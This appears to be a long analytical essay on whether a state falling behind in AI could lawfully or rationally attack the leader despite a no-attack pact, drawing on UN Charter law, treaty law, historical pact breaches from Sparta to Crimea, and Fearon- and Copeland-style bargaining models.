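Under international law, a country that leads in AI does not attack a rival by outgrowing it, selling it AI and trying to persuade the rival's voters. A rival that wants to call the pact broken must claim that the leader violated the substance of the pact while complying with its wording, and lawyers give that claim little support. Governments have still made similar claims for more than two thousand years, and some then went to war.

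### What counts as force

When two members of the United Nations sign a no-attack pact, they repeat a promise that already binds them. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. The main exception, Article 51, lets members defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

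The UN Charter does not define force, and a state can arguably lose its "political independence" to a creditor as well as to an army. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the Charter's ban on force to economic pressure. The conference rejected the amendment, and most lawyers have since read "force" as armed force, though some governments continued to dispute this. In 1964 the Yugoslav delegate on a United Nations committee called the failed amendment irrelevant, arguing that the Charter was a constitutional text with a value of its own.

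"Armed attack" is narrower still. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for the Contra rebels, the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force and excluded minor border incidents. Some governments think a state may also strike first if an armed attack is imminent. A preventive war is illegal even on that reading, because a rival that expects to be poorer and weaker in ten years is not expecting an armed attack.

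Diplomats considered wider definitions of aggression and rejected them. League of Nations bodies discussed industrial mobilisation and propaganda as possible signs of aggression, according to *The United Nations Consensus Definition Of Aggression*. The London *Convention for the Definition of Aggression* (1933) left both out of its list of military acts. Under its third article, no political, military or economic consideration can excuse those acts.

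An annex lists examples of excuses for aggression that the signatories refused to accept, including the other state's political or economic system, a revolution there, a break in economic relations, a financial boycott, and harm to a state's "material or moral rights or interests". These cover most of what the rival in the fifteen-year scenario could complain about. If the leader cut off the rival's computing and the rival bombed the leader's data centres in reply, the rival would be the aggressor, because it would have committed a listed act of aggression first. The signatories also agreed in the annex's last line that the convention could never make an unlawful act on the list of excuses lawful, so they were not approving boycotts (Equipo Nizkor, *London Convention Relating to the Definition of Aggression*, 1933).

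This definition made it easy to identify the aggressor, but it did not protect the victims. The Soviet Union, which had proposed it, invaded Poland and Finland in 1939 and annexed Estonia and Latvia in 1940, though all four had accepted the convention.

The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974) has the same design. It defines aggression as the use of armed force, gives examples such as invasion, bombardment and the blockade of ports, and rules out political and economic justifications. Under this definition, a company that closes a country's cloud accounts is not committing aggression, even if it does more damage than a naval blockade would.

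The Security Council may decide that acts outside the list also count, which gives the rival a small chance of a finding in its favor. But if the leader is a permanent member, as the United States and China are, it can veto any such finding. Wilmshurst notes in *Definition of Aggression* that the Council has hardly ever used the text as a guide. Governments needed four special committees to agree on the text, partly because many feared that any list would be incomplete.

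### Cyber operations and the edge of armed attack

Some governments now accept that an operation without bombs or soldiers could count as an armed attack. NATO's members declared at their 2021 Brussels summit that significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, together amount to one. Their 2022 Strategic Concept extended this to hybrid operations, which mix methods such as sabotage, disinformation and economic pressure. Either kind of operation could lead the alliance to invoke its mutual defence clause.

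France went further in 2019, when its defence ministry stated that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage, even without killing anyone, and that several smaller operations could together count as one. The Dutch government wrote that year that it could not rule out treating a cyber operation with a very serious financial or economic impact as a use of force. In 2021, Norway took a similar view of digital sabotage that destabilised a country's banks.

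These positions help a rival that has suffered sabotage much more than one that has merely become dependent, because they concern hostile operations against a state's systems. Hospitals' contracts for diagnostic software don't amount to an armed attack, no matter how many there are. The case is harder when a supplier shuts down a payments network it was running under contract. That might do as much economic damage as a hack, and a government in the middle of a banking collapse would probably not care much whether a shutdown or a hack had caused it.

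NATO has a reason to keep its wording vague, since an enemy that doesn't know where the line is may stay further away from it. But a rival's government can use the same vagueness to say that ten years of intrusions and outages amount to an armed attack. It could then claim that the leader broke the pact's actual words, not just its substance, and that Article 51 entitles it to reply with force. Cyber operations would give the rival a more plausible legal excuse for war than anything else the leader might do.

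### Coercive intervention

A separate rule covers pressure that falls short of force. A state may not use coercion to interfere in matters that another state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The scope of this rule depends on what counts as coercion, which no treaty defines, as Denmark's government notes in a statement summarised by the Cyber Policy Portal.

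Lawyers understand coercion in two main ways. In the first, a state makes a demand and threatens harm if another state refuses. The leader might tell its rival to scrap a missile programme or lose access to computing. In the second, a state removes the other state's control over a decision without demanding anything, for example by hacking an election to change the vote count.

Outcompeting a rival economically is neither of these. The leader makes no demand of the rival by growing, and the rival's parliament can still pass whatever laws it likes, though it will have less money to carry them out.

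Experts disagree about whether influence operations count as coercion. According to CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, persuasion or propaganda alone is not coercion in either sense. Wheatley (2020), in *Foreign Interference in Elections under the Non-intervention Principle*, would include disinformation campaigns intended to manipulate a population's views or paralyse its government. Even if Wheatley is right, a leader could stay within the law by having its chatbots make only accurate claims. It might lose little influence by doing so, because false claims worked no better than true ones in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

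Infrastructure capture is lawful while the leader is only selling to the rival. It may become unlawful when the leader uses the rival's dependence to extract concessions, but the main precedent weighs against this. In its 1986 case, Nicaragua complained that the United States had stopped its aid, cut its sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo. The International Court of Justice found that these measures did not breach the customary rule against intervention, and gave no reasons. Western governments have generally opposed treating economic pressure as unlawful, and the United States has kept its embargo on Cuba for more than sixty years.

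Some legal authority supports the other side. In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus the Friendly Relations Declaration, under which no state may use economic measures to force another to subordinate its sovereign rights. The European Union adopted a regulation in 2023 that lets it retaliate against countries that use trade or investment restrictions to dictate its policies. Some lawyers would count a threat as coercive whenever the threatened harm is severe enough, even if carrying it out would be legal. On that view, the leader's position gets worse as the rival becomes more dependent, because carrying out the same threat would do more harm.

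A rival that proved unlawful intervention would still have no right to attack. It could take countermeasures, which are steps that would normally break its own obligations to the leader, such as ignoring the leader's patents. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the injured state must first ask the wrongdoer to stop or make amends, that its response must be proportionate, and that the response should aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance. Countermeasures may not involve force. They are a poor remedy for a state whose banks run on the leader's servers, since the leader can probably hurt it more in return.

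### Ending the pact itself

The law of treaties, most of which governments wrote down in the Vienna Convention of 1969, governs the claim of a breach in substance. Under Article 60, one party to a two-state treaty may end or suspend it if the other commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its "object or purpose".

The reference to purpose helps the rival only if the leader has violated a provision. A bare no-attack pact has only one provision that matters, the promise not to attack, and the leader has kept it. The two governments would also disagree about the pact's purpose. The leader would say that they signed to avoid a war and have avoided one, while the rival would say that it signed to protect its independence, which it has lost. Both could be sincere, and a short pact may contain nothing that settles the disagreement.

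International judges have accepted something like a breach in substance at least once. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua, along with attacks on Nicaraguan territory, was calculated to defeat the object and purpose of the two countries' 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation. In the same judgment, the Court found that the economic measures were not unlawful intervention. The result on the treaty depended on its subject. An embargo plainly defeats a promise of free commerce, but it is much less clear that it defeats a promise not to invade. The Court awarded Nicaragua reparations and did not suggest that Nicaragua could have answered the embargo with an attack.

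A dispute over the Danube shows how hard it is to escape a treaty by other arguments. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams. Hungary later abandoned its share, and Czechoslovakia began a substitute project that would divert much of the river into a canal on its own side. In May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty was over. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. The International Court of Justice later ruled that the treaty was still in force.

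The judges found that Hungary had acted too early, because Czechoslovakia was entitled to build the works and broke the treaty only when it put them into operation. A rival that attacks in the sixth year because of what the leader will be able to do in the fifteenth would also be acting too early. The Court also held that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify ending it. If the leader meddles in the rival's elections, it may violate the rule against intervention, but that doesn't release the rival from a pact that has no terms about elections.

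Article 62 of the Vienna Convention also lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It applies only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, the parties did not foresee the change, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. Hungary argued that the collapse of communism was such a change, since the dams had been a vehicle for "socialist integration". The Court rejected this argument because, according to Casebriefs, a site for law students, the political and economic conditions of 1977 were not closely enough tied to the treaty's goals.

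The rival could do better than Hungary on that point, because the balance of power is more closely tied to a no-attack pact than communism was to a dam. Its argument would still fail because the change was foreseeable, since governments that sign a pact during an AI race know that one of them may win it. The obligation has not changed either. In the fifteenth year, as in the first, the rival only has to refrain from attacking, even though doing so may have become ruinous.

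A rival that overcame all this would have to notify the leader in writing, normally wait at least three months for objections, and then try to settle any dispute peacefully. If it succeeded, it would be free only from the pact, and Article 2(4) of the Charter would still forbid it to attack.

For two UN members with a bare no-attack pact, the rules give roughly these answers:

| What the leader does | Force or aggression? | Unlawful intervention? | Breach of the pact? |
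|---|---|---|---|
| Outgrows the rival | No | No | No |
| Runs chatbots that persuade the rival's voters | No | Disputed if they spread disinformation, otherwise probably not | No |
| Changes the vote count by hacking | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Sells the rival computing it comes to depend on | No | No | No |
| Threatens to cut off computing unless the rival changes its policy | No | Disputed, with a stronger case if the harm would be severe | No |
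| Sabotages the rival's banks or power grid | Possibly, if the effects are grave | Yes, if it aims to coerce | Possibly |

Changed circumstances don't appear in the table because the answer is much the same in every row. The plea would probably fail.

### Sparta and Athens, 432 BC

Governments sometimes leave a pact without a good legal argument. In 446–445 BC, Athens and Sparta ended a war with a treaty that was supposed to last thirty years. Its full text is lost, but the main terms are known. Each side listed its allies, cities on neither list could join either side, and neither side could go to war if the other was willing to submit the dispute to arbitration.

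According to Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Sparta's allies came to complain about Athens in the fourteenth year of the treaty. Corinth objected that Athens was besieging Corinthian citizens in Potidaea, a Corinthian colony that paid tribute to Athens. Megara's complaint was economic. Athens had passed the Megarian Decree, which shut Megara's traders out of the Athenian market and every harbour in the Athenian empire, and Megara said this violated the treaty. The Athenian leader Pericles later replied that nothing in the treaty forbade the decree, and as far as the surviving evidence shows, he was right.

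In Thucydides' account, an ephor, one of Sparta's chief magistrates, closed the debate by urging the assembly not to let the Athenians "become greater". He then asked it to vote on a different question, whether Athens had broken the treaty, by dividing into two groups. A large majority joined the group that thought it had.

Thucydides thought the Spartans voted as they did mainly because they feared the growth of Athenian power, having seen most of Greece already under Athenian control, rather than because their allies' arguments had persuaded them. Sparta's next actions fit this reading. Athens had offered arbitration, and the Spartan king Archidamus had advised against going to war while that offer stood. Over the following months, Sparta sent embassies with new demands so that it would have the best possible pretext for war if Athens refused. One embassy said that revoking the Megarian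 Decree would prevent the war. Athens kept the decree, and in 431 BC Sparta's ally Thebes attacked Plataea, an Athenian ally, in peacetime. Sparta then invaded Athenian territory.

After ten years of fighting and a humiliating defeat at Pylos, many Spartans came to think they had been in the wrong when the war began, because the Thebans had struck during a truce and Sparta had refused arbitration. They felt they had deserved their bad luck. They returned to war more confidently in 413 BC, after Athens had raided Spartan land and also refused arbitration.

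Sparta's declaration of war on Athens resembles the AI scenario more than any modern case does, because Sparta was afraid of being overtaken. But Athens had not grown peacefully. It was besieging a city with Corinthians inside it, although Thucydides says the Corinthians were fighting privately and the truce still held. The account of Sparta's motive also comes from Thucydides alone, an Athenian general inferring what a foreign assembly had felt.

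### Germany and Poland, 1939

In their ten-year declaration of January 1934, Germany and Poland promised to settle their disputes directly and never to use force to decide them. Neither side had a right to leave early. Each government also confirmed that its existing obligations to other countries didn't conflict with the declaration, and this protected Poland's alliance with France.

On 31 March 1939, two weeks after German troops occupied Prague, Britain promised to help Poland if anyone threatened its independence. Poland promised to help Britain in return. On 28 April Hitler told the Reichstag that Poland had thereby broken the 1934 declaration, and Germany informed Warsaw in a memorandum that the declaration was no longer in force. Poland had not threatened Germany, but Hitler argued that it had broken the declaration in substance by joining a scheme of encirclement and so destroying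 the understanding on which the declaration rested. The Polish government answered that the British guarantee was purely defensive and would matter only if Germany attacked.

Germany had begun preparing for war before the speech. On 3 April, the high command told the armed forces to be ready to invade Poland at any time from 1 September. In May, Hitler told his generals that Danzig, the port city he was publicly demanding, was not the real issue and that Germany needed living space in the east.

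By the time Germany invaded on 1 September, its government had switched to a simpler justification. The night before, SS men posing as Poles had raided a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and Hitler told the Reichstag that Polish soldiers had fired on German soil. Presumably he thought an invented attack would persuade more people than a complaint about an alliance.

### The Soviet Union and Japan, 1945

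In the neutrality pact they signed in April 1941, the Soviet Union and Japan made two main promises, to respect each other's territory and to stay neutral if the other was at war with a third country. The pact's term was five years, and it would renew automatically unless one side gave notice a year before the end.

On 5 April 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, gave the Japanese ambassador notice to end the pact. He said it had lost its meaning because the situation had changed completely since 1941. Germany had attacked the Soviet Union, and Japan was helping Germany and fighting the Soviet Union's allies, Britain and the United States. Molotov used these changed circumstances to explain a notice that the treaty already allowed him to give. When the ambassador pressed him, he conceded that the pact would remain in force until April 1946.

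At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin agreed to break the Soviet Union's neutrality pact with Japan. He promised Roosevelt and Churchill that he would enter the war against Japan two or three months after Germany's defeat, in exchange for southern Sakhalin, the Kuril Islands and privileges in Manchuria. The Soviet Union declared war on 8 August and invaded Manchuria the next day, with about eight months of the pact left.

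The Allies had to find a justification while the troops prepared. At the Potsdam conference in July, Molotov asked them to formally request Soviet entry into the war. In a letter drafted by his advisers, President Truman argued to Stalin that the Soviet Union's duties under the new UN Charter outranked its pact with Japan. Japan's government, meanwhile, spent the summer asking Moscow to mediate a peace. The claim that the pact had lost its meaning did not cause this war, and Molotov's concession that it was still in force may have helped hide the coming attack.

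### Russia and Ukraine, 2014

In December 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders and to refrain from the threat or use of force against it. They also promised not to use economic coercion to make Ukraine subordinate its sovereign rights to their interests, so the memorandum covers more than a no-attack pact would. Its signatories have disagreed about whether it is legally binding.

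After months of protest, Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled Kyiv in February 2014 and parliament installed a new government. At a press conference on 4 March, a journalist asked Vladimir Putin about the Budapest Memorandum. Putin called the change of power an unconstitutional coup. He said that if it was a revolution, as others claimed, then a new state had emerged in Ukraine, as one had in Russia in 1917, and Russia had signed no binding agreements with it.

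The argument is legally wrong, because a state's treaties survive a change of government. Putin was claiming that Russia's partner no longer existed, not that Ukraine had cheated. If that were true, Russia could not have broken its promise.

By then, Russian troops without insignia had been taking over Crimea for about five days. Putin said in a documentary broadcast a year later that he had ended an all-night meeting on 22–23 February by ordering work on returning Crimea to Russia. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March 2014. Its likely motives included keeping its naval base at Sevastopol and stopping Ukraine's move towards the European Union and NATO. It launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

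The second motive makes this case relevant to influence operations. Moscow claimed that Western governments had organised the change of power, so by its own account it was losing a neighbour to foreign political influence. It responded with force against the neighbour, but not against the nuclear-armed states it blamed.

### A cause of war or a cover for one

Three of the four governments had decided on war, or were preparing for it, before they declared that the pact no longer held. The gap was 25 days for Germany, nearly eight weeks for the Soviet Union and nine days for Russia. Hitler could still have cancelled the plan Germany ordered in April, but nothing suggests that different Polish conduct would have led him to do so. In all three cases, the declaration looks like a justification for a decision the government had already made.

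Sparta is harder to judge because its assembly decided on the breach and the war together. If Sparta's offer was sincere, Athens could have prevented war that year by revoking the Megarian Decree, and the grievance was a real cause. If Thucydides is right about the motive, Sparta would have found another complaint. Historians still disagree about this. The guilt that Thucydides reports suggests that many Spartans cared whether they had been in the right, and that not everyone saw the vote as a formality.

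Accusing a rival of breaking a pact can also help a government go to war for other reasons. The ephor needed a majority, and it was easier to ask the assembly whether Athens had done wrong than whether Sparta was afraid. Mattes and Vonnahme's theory also suggests that accusations can help. If a government keeps its promises partly to avoid looking dishonest, a believable story about the other side's dishonesty reduces the damage that going to war does to its reputation. Such a story helps most when people at home or among its allies are undecided.

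All four governments publicly pointed to an event, such as a trade ban, a guarantee, a war elsewhere or a revolution, and none called its partner's growth a breach in itself. A rival overtaken in AI would probably do the same, and the leader's actions would give it plenty of events to choose from. It could cite an export ban, a suspended cloud contract or a leaked influence campaign when its real complaint was the size of the leader's economy. A leader that avoided such acts would take away the rival's best arguments, but the rival might still have reasons to fear it.

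These cases can't show how often a sense of betrayal leads to war, because war followed in all of them. Some governments have complained of economic coercion and gone no further. Belarus received its own version of the Budapest Memorandum in 1994, and in 2013 it accused the United States of imposing sanctions that violated the memorandum's promise on economic coercion. The American embassy replied that the memorandum was not legally binding and that the sanctions were consistent with it anyway, and the dispute ended there. In the same year, Russian customs officers held up Ukrainian exports for several days while Moscow was pressing Kyiv to reject a trade agreement with the European Union. Ukraine had a fairly good case that this broke the memorandum, but it did not respond with force.

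Belarus and Ukraine had real economic grievances but no prospect of winning a war over them, while Germany, the Soviet Union and Russia had weak grievances but expected to win. Military opportunity explains this pattern better than the strength of the grievance does. A nuclear-armed state falling behind in AI fits neither group, because it would have a serious grievance and, for a few more years, weapons that could hurt the leading state.

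## Why a state falling behind might attack despite a pact

A nuclear-armed state that is falling behind in AI can lose a great deal by either waiting or fighting. Political scientists who treat war as a failure of bargaining have modeled when waiting is worse. In their models, the decision depends mainly on how fast power is shifting and how destructive war would be. A promise not to attack and a belief that the other side has cheated both matter much less than one might expect.

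### Why war is a puzzle

Every side in a war loses lives and money, so two governments that can roughly predict how a war would end should be able to agree on something like that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

In his example, two states have $100 to divide. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any peaceful split that leaves each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the total, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − cA and p + cB. This range exists as long as war costs something, even if one side is far stronger. If A has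 a 90 percent chance of winning, the range shifts so that A gets a larger share.

So to explain a war, we have to show why the two states couldn't make a deal, not just that one was strong or the other was in decline.

Rivals may go to war because they can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon doubts that this happens often, because governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal, or draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that even when the stakes can't be divided, there are agreements both sides would prefer to war, and that the difficulty is getting them to keep to one.

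A better explanation is that governments hide their strength and resolve, so one of them may demand too much. AI could make this worse because, as Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, satellites can show roughly how much computing a country has but not which algorithms it is running. More openness might help, but Delaney concedes that it could also make a government more frightened by showing it how far behind it was. Powell gives a reason to take that risk seriously, arguing that some wars begin because a state has become confident that it faces an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy, as Britain did in 1939.

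The remaining explanation is a commitment problem, and it applies even if both governments know everything about each other.

### When waiting is worse than fighting

Suppose the leader and the rival disagree about trade terms, territory and influence over their neighbours, and that everything in dispute is worth 1 a year. The rival would win a war with probability p1 if they fought this year, but only p2 if they fought later. War lowers the rival's payoff by c a year whether it wins or loses, and the winner gets everything in dispute from then on. The rival gives each year δ times as much weight as the year before.

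If the rival attacks now, it can expect p1 − c every year. Because 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), attacking is worth

(p1 − c)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, the most the leader can give it this year is everything in dispute, which is worth 1. From next year the leader will concede only what the rival could win by fighting, which is p2 − c a year, or nothing if p2 is smaller than c. Those later concessions are worth δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ) today. The rival therefore attacks if

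(p1 − c)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(p2 − c)/(1 − δ)

This is equivalent to a condition Fearon derived, although he tracked the rising state's chance of winning and counted the losses from war once instead of every year.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates, and don't come from Fearon or Powell. Let δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.5 and c = 0.1. Attacking now is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4, and waiting is worth 1 + 9 × (p2 − 0.1), or 0.1 + 9 × p2. The rival attacks if p2 will be below about 0.43. If it expects its chance to fall to 0.3, waiting is worth only 2.8, even though the leader is offering it everything in dispute this year.

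A fall of seven percentage points in a single year is thus enough for war. Over all future years, a cost of 0.1 a year equals losing everything in dispute for one full year. A more patient rival is more willing to attack because it cares more about the bad years ahead. With δ = 0.95, it attacks if p2 will be below 0.47.

The assumption about the leader's later behaviour doesn't require the leader to be unusually greedy. Next year the rival will accept a worse deal, because it would get less from fighting by then. The leader can promise now not to take advantage of this, but nothing will make it keep the promise. A more generous leader makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the leader would also lose 0.1 a year from war, and the two sides always split equally what they avoid losing by not fighting. The rival then gets p2 a year instead of p2 − 0.1, and it attacks only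 if p2 will be below a third.

Powell puts the same idea in a more general form. A declining state attacks when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by staying at peace. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are fighting over, and the declining state's chance of winning drops by Δ. If the states are very patient, it attacks when

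Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a drop of just over 11 points is enough. If war destroys a third, the drop must exceed 50 points. If it destroys half, no drop is large enough.

The rival does not expect the leader to attack in any of this. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling the Gulf's oil would have given it considerable leverage over the United States, which relied on that oil. A no-attack pact does not protect a state from having to accept such a peace.

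### What a pact changes

In this model, a pact can matter by adding a penalty for attacking. Suppose a government that breaks the pact suffers a one-time penalty R in lost trust, trade and allies, and let R be 0.5, or half a year's worth of everything in dispute.

If this penalty applies whenever the rival attacks, attacking now is worth 3.5 instead of 4. But its threat to attack next year is also worth 0.5 less, and the leader knows this, so it offers less. Waiting is now worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 × (p2 − 0.1) − 0.5) = 9 × p2 − 0.35. The rival attacks if p2 will be below 0.428, compared with 0.433 without the pact. The threshold barely changes because the pact makes both choices worse by almost the same amount.

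The pact deters the rival more if the penalty applies only to an attack this year. This might happen if the pact were about to expire, or if other governments would later forgive a state for rebelling against a dominant power. The rival can then still use the threat of war next year, so waiting keeps its original value and the threshold falls to about 0.38. Oddly, a short pact could therefore prevent this kind of war better than a permanent one. Negotiators shouldn't rely on this conclusion too much, because the model leaves out the chance that the leader would attack once the pact had expired.

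Raising the annual losses from war has much the same effect as the permanent penalty. The threshold hardly moves until the losses are large enough to rule out an attack altogether.

| Assumptions, with δ = 0.9 and p1 = 0.5 | The rival attacks now if p2 will be below |
|---|---|
| No pact, c = 0.1 | 0.433 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for any attack, c = 0.1 | 0.428 |
| Penalty of 0.5 for attacking this year only, c = 0.1 | 0.378 |
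| Penalty of 3 for any attack, c = 0.1 | It never attacks |
| No pact, c = 0.3 | 0.411 |
| No pact, c = 0.45 | It never attacks |

With c = 0.45, attacking is worth 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The rival can get 1 by accepting this year's offer, so it prefers to wait even if the leader gives it nothing afterwards. If c were below 0.4, it would prefer to attack. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to expect c to be as high as 0.45, but c depends on more than the damage from bombs. As Fearon notes, his cost term measures the cost of war relative to what a state could gain by winning. A government that believed its country's independence was at stake would have a lower c than one quarrelling over tariffs, even if both expected to lose the same number of cities.

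The rival might also claim that the leader has broken the pact in substance. If everyone believes this, nobody punishes the rival for attacking, and R falls to zero. The threshold in the table then rises from 0.428 to 0.433, or from 0.378 to 0.433 if others would have punished only an early attack. In the first case, the accusation changes the decision only for a rival that was already almost indifferent. In the second, it matters somewhat more. This fits the historical pattern in which the prospect of winning explained war better than the strength of the grievance did.

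But the model assumes that governments calculate, and a sense of betrayal could make a leader too angry to do so. It could also make citizens more willing to accept losses, which amounts to a lower c. Fearon himself says that irrational leaders and domestic politics doubtless matter as causes of war.

### Does the argument fit non-military dominance?

Fearon and Powell mostly had armies in mind. Their argument covers a rival that is peacefully losing ground to a leader in AI only if the leader's gains worsen the rival's prospects in a future conflict, the rival sees this coming, an attack could prevent it, and the leader cannot credibly promise restraint.

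An economic lead does not automatically lower p2, because a small nuclear arsenal may protect a poor country about as well as a rich one. But the rival would still have to pay for that protection, and Powell describes another reason a state might go to war, which is that deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. A rival with a shrinking share of the world's income might begin to think that way if it had to keep its submarines hidden from ever better AI.

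*Economic Dependence, Political Leverage, and War* (Benson, Smith and Dong, 2024) presents a model in which a state may attack even though military power stays fixed. Two states trade while bargaining over a political dispute. Each year they keep trading, there is some chance that they will become more dependent on each other. Leaving the relationship would then hurt them more, and so would fighting, because war cuts off trade. A state that would lose little from a cut-off can use its partner's dependence to demand concessions. The states bargain and stay at peace if dependence is stable, but a state that expects to become much more dependent very soon may attack while it can still bear the loss of trade.

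The earlier formula gives a similar result if the rival's chance of winning stays at 0.5 every year but its annual cost of war rises. Suppose that cost will rise next year from 0.1 to more than about 0.17 because the rival's hospitals and banks will be running on the leader's servers. The rival then attacks now. Infrastructure capture could therefore give it a reason for war even if its armed forces had not weakened.

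Benson and colleagues nevertheless expect such wars to be rare, because either state can stop trading before it becomes too dependent. Refusing the contract hurts a rival, but much less than war would. This seems an important difference between the routes to dominance, since a rival has no comparable way to opt out of the leader's growth.

The model fits influence operations least well because it treats each state as a single actor with fixed aims. A successful operation might give the rival state a government that didn't want to fight. The danger of war would come earlier, from the government about to lose office. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war its country would rather avoid, if winning would help it stay in power. A government that saw foreign chatbots helping its opponents might be such a faction, although it would be fighting as much to keep its own position as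 to protect its country's independence.

The rival also has to foresee its decline while it can still act. In Fearon's model the two governments agree about who is getting stronger, and this shared knowledge is part of what causes the war. With the original numbers, a rival that notices only after its chance of winning has fallen to 0.2 doesn't attack, no matter what it expects next, because fighting is then worth no more than this year's offer.

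An attack also probably wouldn't solve the rival's problem. In the model, the winner of a war takes everything permanently. A strike on the leader's data centres would destroy machines, but the leader would still have its engineers and probably copies of its models. The rival might gain only a few years, and would then face a very angry and still more capable enemy. Sytsma's finding that even peaceful measures usually fail once a lead is self-reinforcing also suggests that an attack would not work. If a strike only delays the outcome, the left-hand side of the formula overstates the value of war.

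The leader's inability to commit looks like the strongest of these premises. The more complete its eventual dominance, the less anyone could punish it for breaking an earlier promise. Delaney makes this argument about a decisive strategic advantage, which by definition lets a state ignore treaties it signed beforehand. The leader has an interest in solving the problem, since it would rather not be attacked while it is still vulnerable. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to limit its new strength or give some of it away, and that European powers used to do something similar when they let others take compensating territory. An AI leader could try to share its gains or slow down, provided its rival could verify this.

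### Fear of being cut off

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that an economically threatened state's choice between war and peace depends on whether it expects to keep its access to trade and investment. He calls this trade expectations theory. Liberal theorists hold that trade prevents war because states don't want to lose the gains, while realists hold that trade makes states vulnerable and therefore more warlike. Copeland thinks either can be right, depending on what a government expects. A state that depends on trade has a reason to keep the peace if it thinks trade will continue, but a reason to fight before the damage is done if it thinks its partner will cut it off.

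Copeland gives a numerical example in his reply to critics in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (2016). Two states that don't trade each have an economy of size 100. Trade raises the first state's economy to 110 but also leads it to specialise, so its economy would fall to 85 if its partner stopped trading. Copeland counts the first state's dependence as the full difference of 25, whereas liberals count only the gain of 10 and realists only the loss of 15. If the partner gained 7 from trade and would fall to 95 without it, the partner's dependence would be only 12, which would give it leverage over the first state.

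A reviewer objected that a state can adapt to being cut off and get back to 100. Copeland replied that this could take years, and that recovering is little comfort if the state's competitors have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. Relative size still matters in his theory because a security-minded government cares about its long-term position, and it chooses war because it expects a cut-off to push it into decline.

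On Copeland's theory, a leader that outgrew its rival but kept selling it chips and models on reliable terms would give it much less reason to attack than a leader that was only slightly ahead but preparing an embargo. But Davidson's analysis suggests that a leader can outgrow the rest of the world only if it keeps its technology from spreading. If Copeland is also right, withholding technology would be both the policy most likely to produce economic dominance and the one most likely to provoke a war over it. Monteiro and Debs (2018) argue in *An Economic Theory of War* that stronger states may hold back the growth of weaker ones out of fear for their own future security, and that a weaker state may prefer war to being held back, even if it is still rising.

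Copeland's account overlaps with Fearon's. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, read it as another commitment problem, because the less dependent state cannot guarantee that it will keep trading. One reason Copeland gives for a state to stop trading is fear of its partner's growth. A government may also lose its legislature's support for trade, or be drawn into a quarrel between its partner and a third country. The rival therefore has to judge the leader's future politics as well as its present intentions.

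Critics dispute how well history supports the theory. Copeland bases it on forty periods of crisis and war among great powers. Benjamin Fordham objects in McAllister and colleagues that this sample leaves out powers that traded heavily and never came close to fighting. He also thinks the theory is really the liberal one with future trade in place of current trade. Morelli and Sonno also object to the sample. In their own statistical test, they found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute when they bought a larger share of their imports from each other, although the effect weakened with distance. This result supports the liberal view more than Copeland's cases do, but it doesn't refute Copeland, because the test measured past trade and his theory is about expectations of future trade.

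Benson and colleagues disagree with Copeland more directly. He treats cutting off trade as a possible cause of war, whereas in their model it can keep the peace by preventing dangerous dependence. Timing may explain much of the difference. A rival that never bought the leader's cloud services loses little when the leader stops selling them, but a rival that has run its power grid on them for ten years could face a national emergency. If so, export controls become more dangerous as the other side organises its economy around the product.

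### How the argument applies to superintelligence

Several recent writers have used Fearon's logic to argue that the race for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, could lead to war. People who want the United States to win this race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) don't try to prove this assumption, but argue that if it is true, other nuclear powers will see a superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and may attack it before it is finished.

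They think a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the leader would not respond with its full arsenal. In their view, the leader could avoid a significant risk of war only if it kept the project secret, or if its rivals didn't understand the importance of superintelligence or believed they could still win the race.

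Delaney similarly thinks that a state that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, rivals could not accept having no guarantee about how the leader would use that advantage. If the leader could bind itself to share the wealth, rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Delaney calls the resulting attack pre-emptive, as do Katzke and Futerman, though it would be preventive.

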